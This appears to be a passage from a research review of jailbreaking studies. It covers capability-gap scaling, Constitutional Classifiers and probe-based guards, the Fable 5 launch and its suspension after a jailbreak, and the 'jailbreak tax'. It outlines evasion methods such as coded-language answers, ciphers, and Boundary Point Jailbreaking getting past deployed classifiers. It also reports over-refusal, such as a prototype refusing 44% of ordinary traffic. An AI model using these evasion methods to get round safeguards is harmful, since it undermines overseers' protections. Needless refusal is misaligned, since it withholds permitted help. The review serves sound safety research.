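How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the attacker's skill, which is hard to measure in human competitions. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers so that they could score attackers and targets on the same benchmark. They removed the refusals from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each.

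More capable models were better at jailbreaking other models and harder to jailbreak themselves. An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose to about 62%, the score of the best attacker, and quickly above that.

To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues define a capability gap,

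δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Here a and t are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores, written as fractions. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%. They fitted a curve for each target, and the middle one predicts an attack success rate of

σ(1.73 · δ − 0.79).

The forecast for human attackers uses this curve and assumes that a person's skill corresponds to a score of 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 89% against a target that scores 62% (a gap of about 1.69), 31% against one that also scores 89.8% (a gap of zero), and 11% against one that scores 95%.

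On this account, greater capability protects a model, contrary to the claim under test, but the protection comes from being more capable than the attacker. If attackers can use models as strong as the target, the capability gap stays at zero and the predicted rate stays at 31%, however capable both become. A strong new open model can therefore make unchanged older systems easier to jailbreak.

Capability predicted resistance much better in Panfilov and colleagues' study than in the competitions. After they set aside four exceptions, a curve based on the target's capability had an R² of 0.83. One reason is that the study covered a wider range of models, and a correlation tends to be stronger across models from very weak to very strong than across a set of leading ones. Another is that people can invent a new approach when the old ones fail, while the models used as attackers had four fixed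 methods. The forecast for human attackers is weak for the same reason, since it assumes that people will do no better than a language model with the same benchmark score.

The study also can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. The targets include Vicuna, an early chat model with little safety training, and much newer commercial products whose developers had worked on safety for years. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure how much computing power was used for safety, but companies rarely publish that figure.

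The four exceptions suggest that safety training can make a large difference. All three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were much harder to break than their capability would predict, even for far stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 resisted because it tends to refuse too much, and that Llama 3 had trained on attacks like the ones they used. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Meta had therefore made weak models resistant, but some of that resistance probably came from over-refusal.

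Panfilov and colleagues credit an earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), with first measuring this negative correlation for jailbreaks that resemble human ones. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, which is easy with a benchmark that tracks capability because a stronger model scores better without any more safety work. On such a benchmark, a model's distance from the trend is a better sign of safety work than its score. By that standard, Llama 2 stands out from new models that only move along the curve. The score itself still matters to someone deciding which model to deploy, because a failed attack does no harm, whatever the reason it failed.

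### Unknown spending, filters and moving targets

Capability training could make models easier to jailbreak even if a precise estimate found no correlation between capability and vulnerability across released models. Suppose this training raises attack success by 10 points, and the companies with the strongest models also spend enough on defence to lower it by 10 points. A chart of released models would then show no relationship, although each model had become easier to jailbreak before the defences offset the change. If companies that neglect safety happen to build strong models, the chart could instead show a relationship even though capability training had no effect. Researchers can't separate the effect of capability training from that of defence without knowing what each company spent on defence.

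Such a history would still show that the loss can be repaired. The best-defended models are among the most capable, so high capability evidently doesn't prevent strong resistance to the attacks tried so far. However, these comparisons rarely measure how often those models refuse harmless requests.

Filters also complicate the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This reasonably approximates what an attacker would face, but any filters on the closed models make the scores a poor way to compare the effects of training.

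Open-weight models offer a cleaner comparison. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a December test in which the evaluation company Arena ran 15 of them as agents. Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and ran each model five times on each request. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Judging by their names, both are the lighter versions of their families, so size is unlikely to explain the gap. The test used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't directly measure how easy the models are to jailbreak.

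A commercial model's responses can also change while its name stays the same, so a single test shows only how the model behaved that day. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to the same 542 biology prompts over time. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores barely moved, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

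## Safeguards outside the weights and what they cost users

A developer can add a guard model, also called a classifier, to make a chat product harder to jailbreak without retraining the chat model. The classifier scores how likely a conversation is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. Because the classifier has its own weights, training the chat model on mathematics or code can't erase what it learned.

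The classifier leaves the chat model's skills intact, but it blocks some harmless requests by mistake and takes computing power to run. If it has to read a whole answer before releasing it, the user also has to wait. Lowering the threshold for blocking stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

Mistaken blocks can outnumber correct ones, because few users ask for anything harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation just after responding. With Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 1% of the others. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the method would flag 78 harmful conversations in a million and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for deciding what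 to investigate, but a classifier that blocks answers needs a much lower false-positive rate.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, to train classifiers. A language model wrote example conversations for each kind, and the researchers added translated, reworded and disguised versions. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the protected model writes it, predicting after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The second classifier can stop the answer partway through, so users don't have to wait for a check at the end.

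Anthropic built a strict prototype safeguard for human attackers to test, and later a milder version that it tested with automated attacks. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product.

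The researchers compared the layers of defence using a sample of the attackers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference, but the attackers had often reworded their questions to look innocent. The results may therefore understate how much safety training helps against more direct attacks.

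The milder version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons, using classifiers made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from the classifiers' training data, from 86% to less than 5%. In 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions and also depended on how many topics the classifiers covered. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when applied to the prototype's broader list of weapons.

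### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could beat the earlier design by scattering a request among harmless material or having the model answer in coded language. Because a classifier that sees only the answer can't always recognise the code, they built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more computing power than the earlier pair of classifiers.

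They then cut the cost by checking everything cheaply and using an expensive classifier only on suspicious conversations. The cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the chat model has already computed while writing its answer. If ψ stands for those numbers, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

σ(w · ψ + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

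In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system based its decision on a weighted average of their scores. A false alarm by the probe therefore usually uses a little more computing power instead of causing a refusal. The table compares four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

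| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier pair | Serious weaknesses | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs less computation than the earlier pair. It adds less than 1%, if the earlier pair added about the 24% that Sharma and colleagues measured for their milder version. In Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, refusals fell from 0.073% of requests with the earlier design to 0.05%, a smaller drop than their comparison with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests. The final system also flagged slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier did. Still, 0.05% is only one request in 2,000, and some of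 those requests may have been harmful.

The evidence that the final system was more robust than the earlier pair is weaker, because attackers found few serious weaknesses. If the final system were only as robust as the earlier pair, it would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

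A determined attacker can still get past these classifiers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. On each of three guarded models, the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier.

### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards removed. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers to detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier detected such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user got a notice.

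Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes harmful requests, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken fallback. It is up to 100 times the 0.05% in the table, though a session can contain many requests and a fallback is milder than a refusal. Much of the difference is probably because Fable 5's classifiers covered most questions about biology and chemistry, while those in the table screened for help with weapons. Anthropic's classifiers had come to burden users less on a fixed task, but the company gave them a much broader task because the model was more capable.

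The safeguards kept Fable 5 users from much of the model's skill in the guarded areas. The same weights scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploiting software flaws when the safeguards were off, but Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks when they were on. Another safeguard limited help with developing advanced language models, and Anthropic did not at first tell users when it applied. Anthropic apologised and agreed to make it visible, according to Fortune (2026).

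Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the restriction to Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that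 conclusion, but it named the models it tested. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* also traces the restriction to Amazon's discovery, and notes that the safeguards were supposed to block this use.

Anthropic said it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only behaviour within the margin. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor in this sense.

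Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The government lifted its restriction on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in its July test.

Some of the restrictions on users turned out to be avoidable. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking health and educational questions benefited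 most, while queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish attack success rates from before and after the change.

Fable 5.1 followed in September, and its cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that reduction came from new rules that, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, let users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. The new rules therefore allowed much of what the June jailbreak had unlocked.

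The same announcement reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. When Fable's safeguards intervened, an older Opus model took over the task. The safeguards therefore seem to have lowered Fable's score by about 5 points, though chance may explain some of the gap. Fable 5.1 still outscored Claude Opus 5, which got 52.3%.

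Greater capability can still make safeguards more of a burden on users. Anthropic says in Fable 5.1's system card that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's "increased cyber capabilities". The classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic widened the margin because of the damage a successful attack could do, not because it had found that capability training weakened the model's refusals. It kept the two levels of access for its November models, as its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes, and expanded the programmes through which cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

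### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Attackers can also get worse answers, because a complicated jailbreak can distract or confuse the model. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. It is separate from the alignment tax, which is the capability lost through safety training and affects all users. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when asked plainly and 60% when the same questions are inside a jailbreak, the relative jailbreak tax is 20/80, or 25%.

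Some jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

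| Model | Average relative loss | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 7.7% | 7.1 |

Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and much of the difference came from how well the models could read them. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Performance generally dropped more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that got past the deployed classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a leading model much less useful to an attacker.

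A successful jailbreak is more dangerous when the model has a smaller jailbreak tax, meaning it loses less accuracy when jailbroken. Suppose a weaker model normally answers 60% of an attacker's questions correctly and loses 33.1% of that accuracy when jailbroken, while a stronger model answers 85% correctly and loses 7.7%. Their accuracy when jailbroken is then about 40% and 78%. If 10% of jailbreak attempts succeed on both, the attacker gets a correct answer in 4.0% of attempts on the weaker model and 7.8% on the stronger one. The stronger model's developer would have to cut the jailbreak success rate to about 5% to give the attacker no more correct answers than the weaker model does.

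None of this shows that capability training makes jailbreaks succeed more often. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions, so they measured how well a model answers through a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak would defeat its safeguards. They also compared different released models instead of testing one before and after capability training. The cipher results do fit the narrower idea that some weak models resist coded requests only because they can't read them. But most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so a model's ability to read a code did not usually make the whole product vulnerable.

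The jailbreak tax may also remain large for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training.
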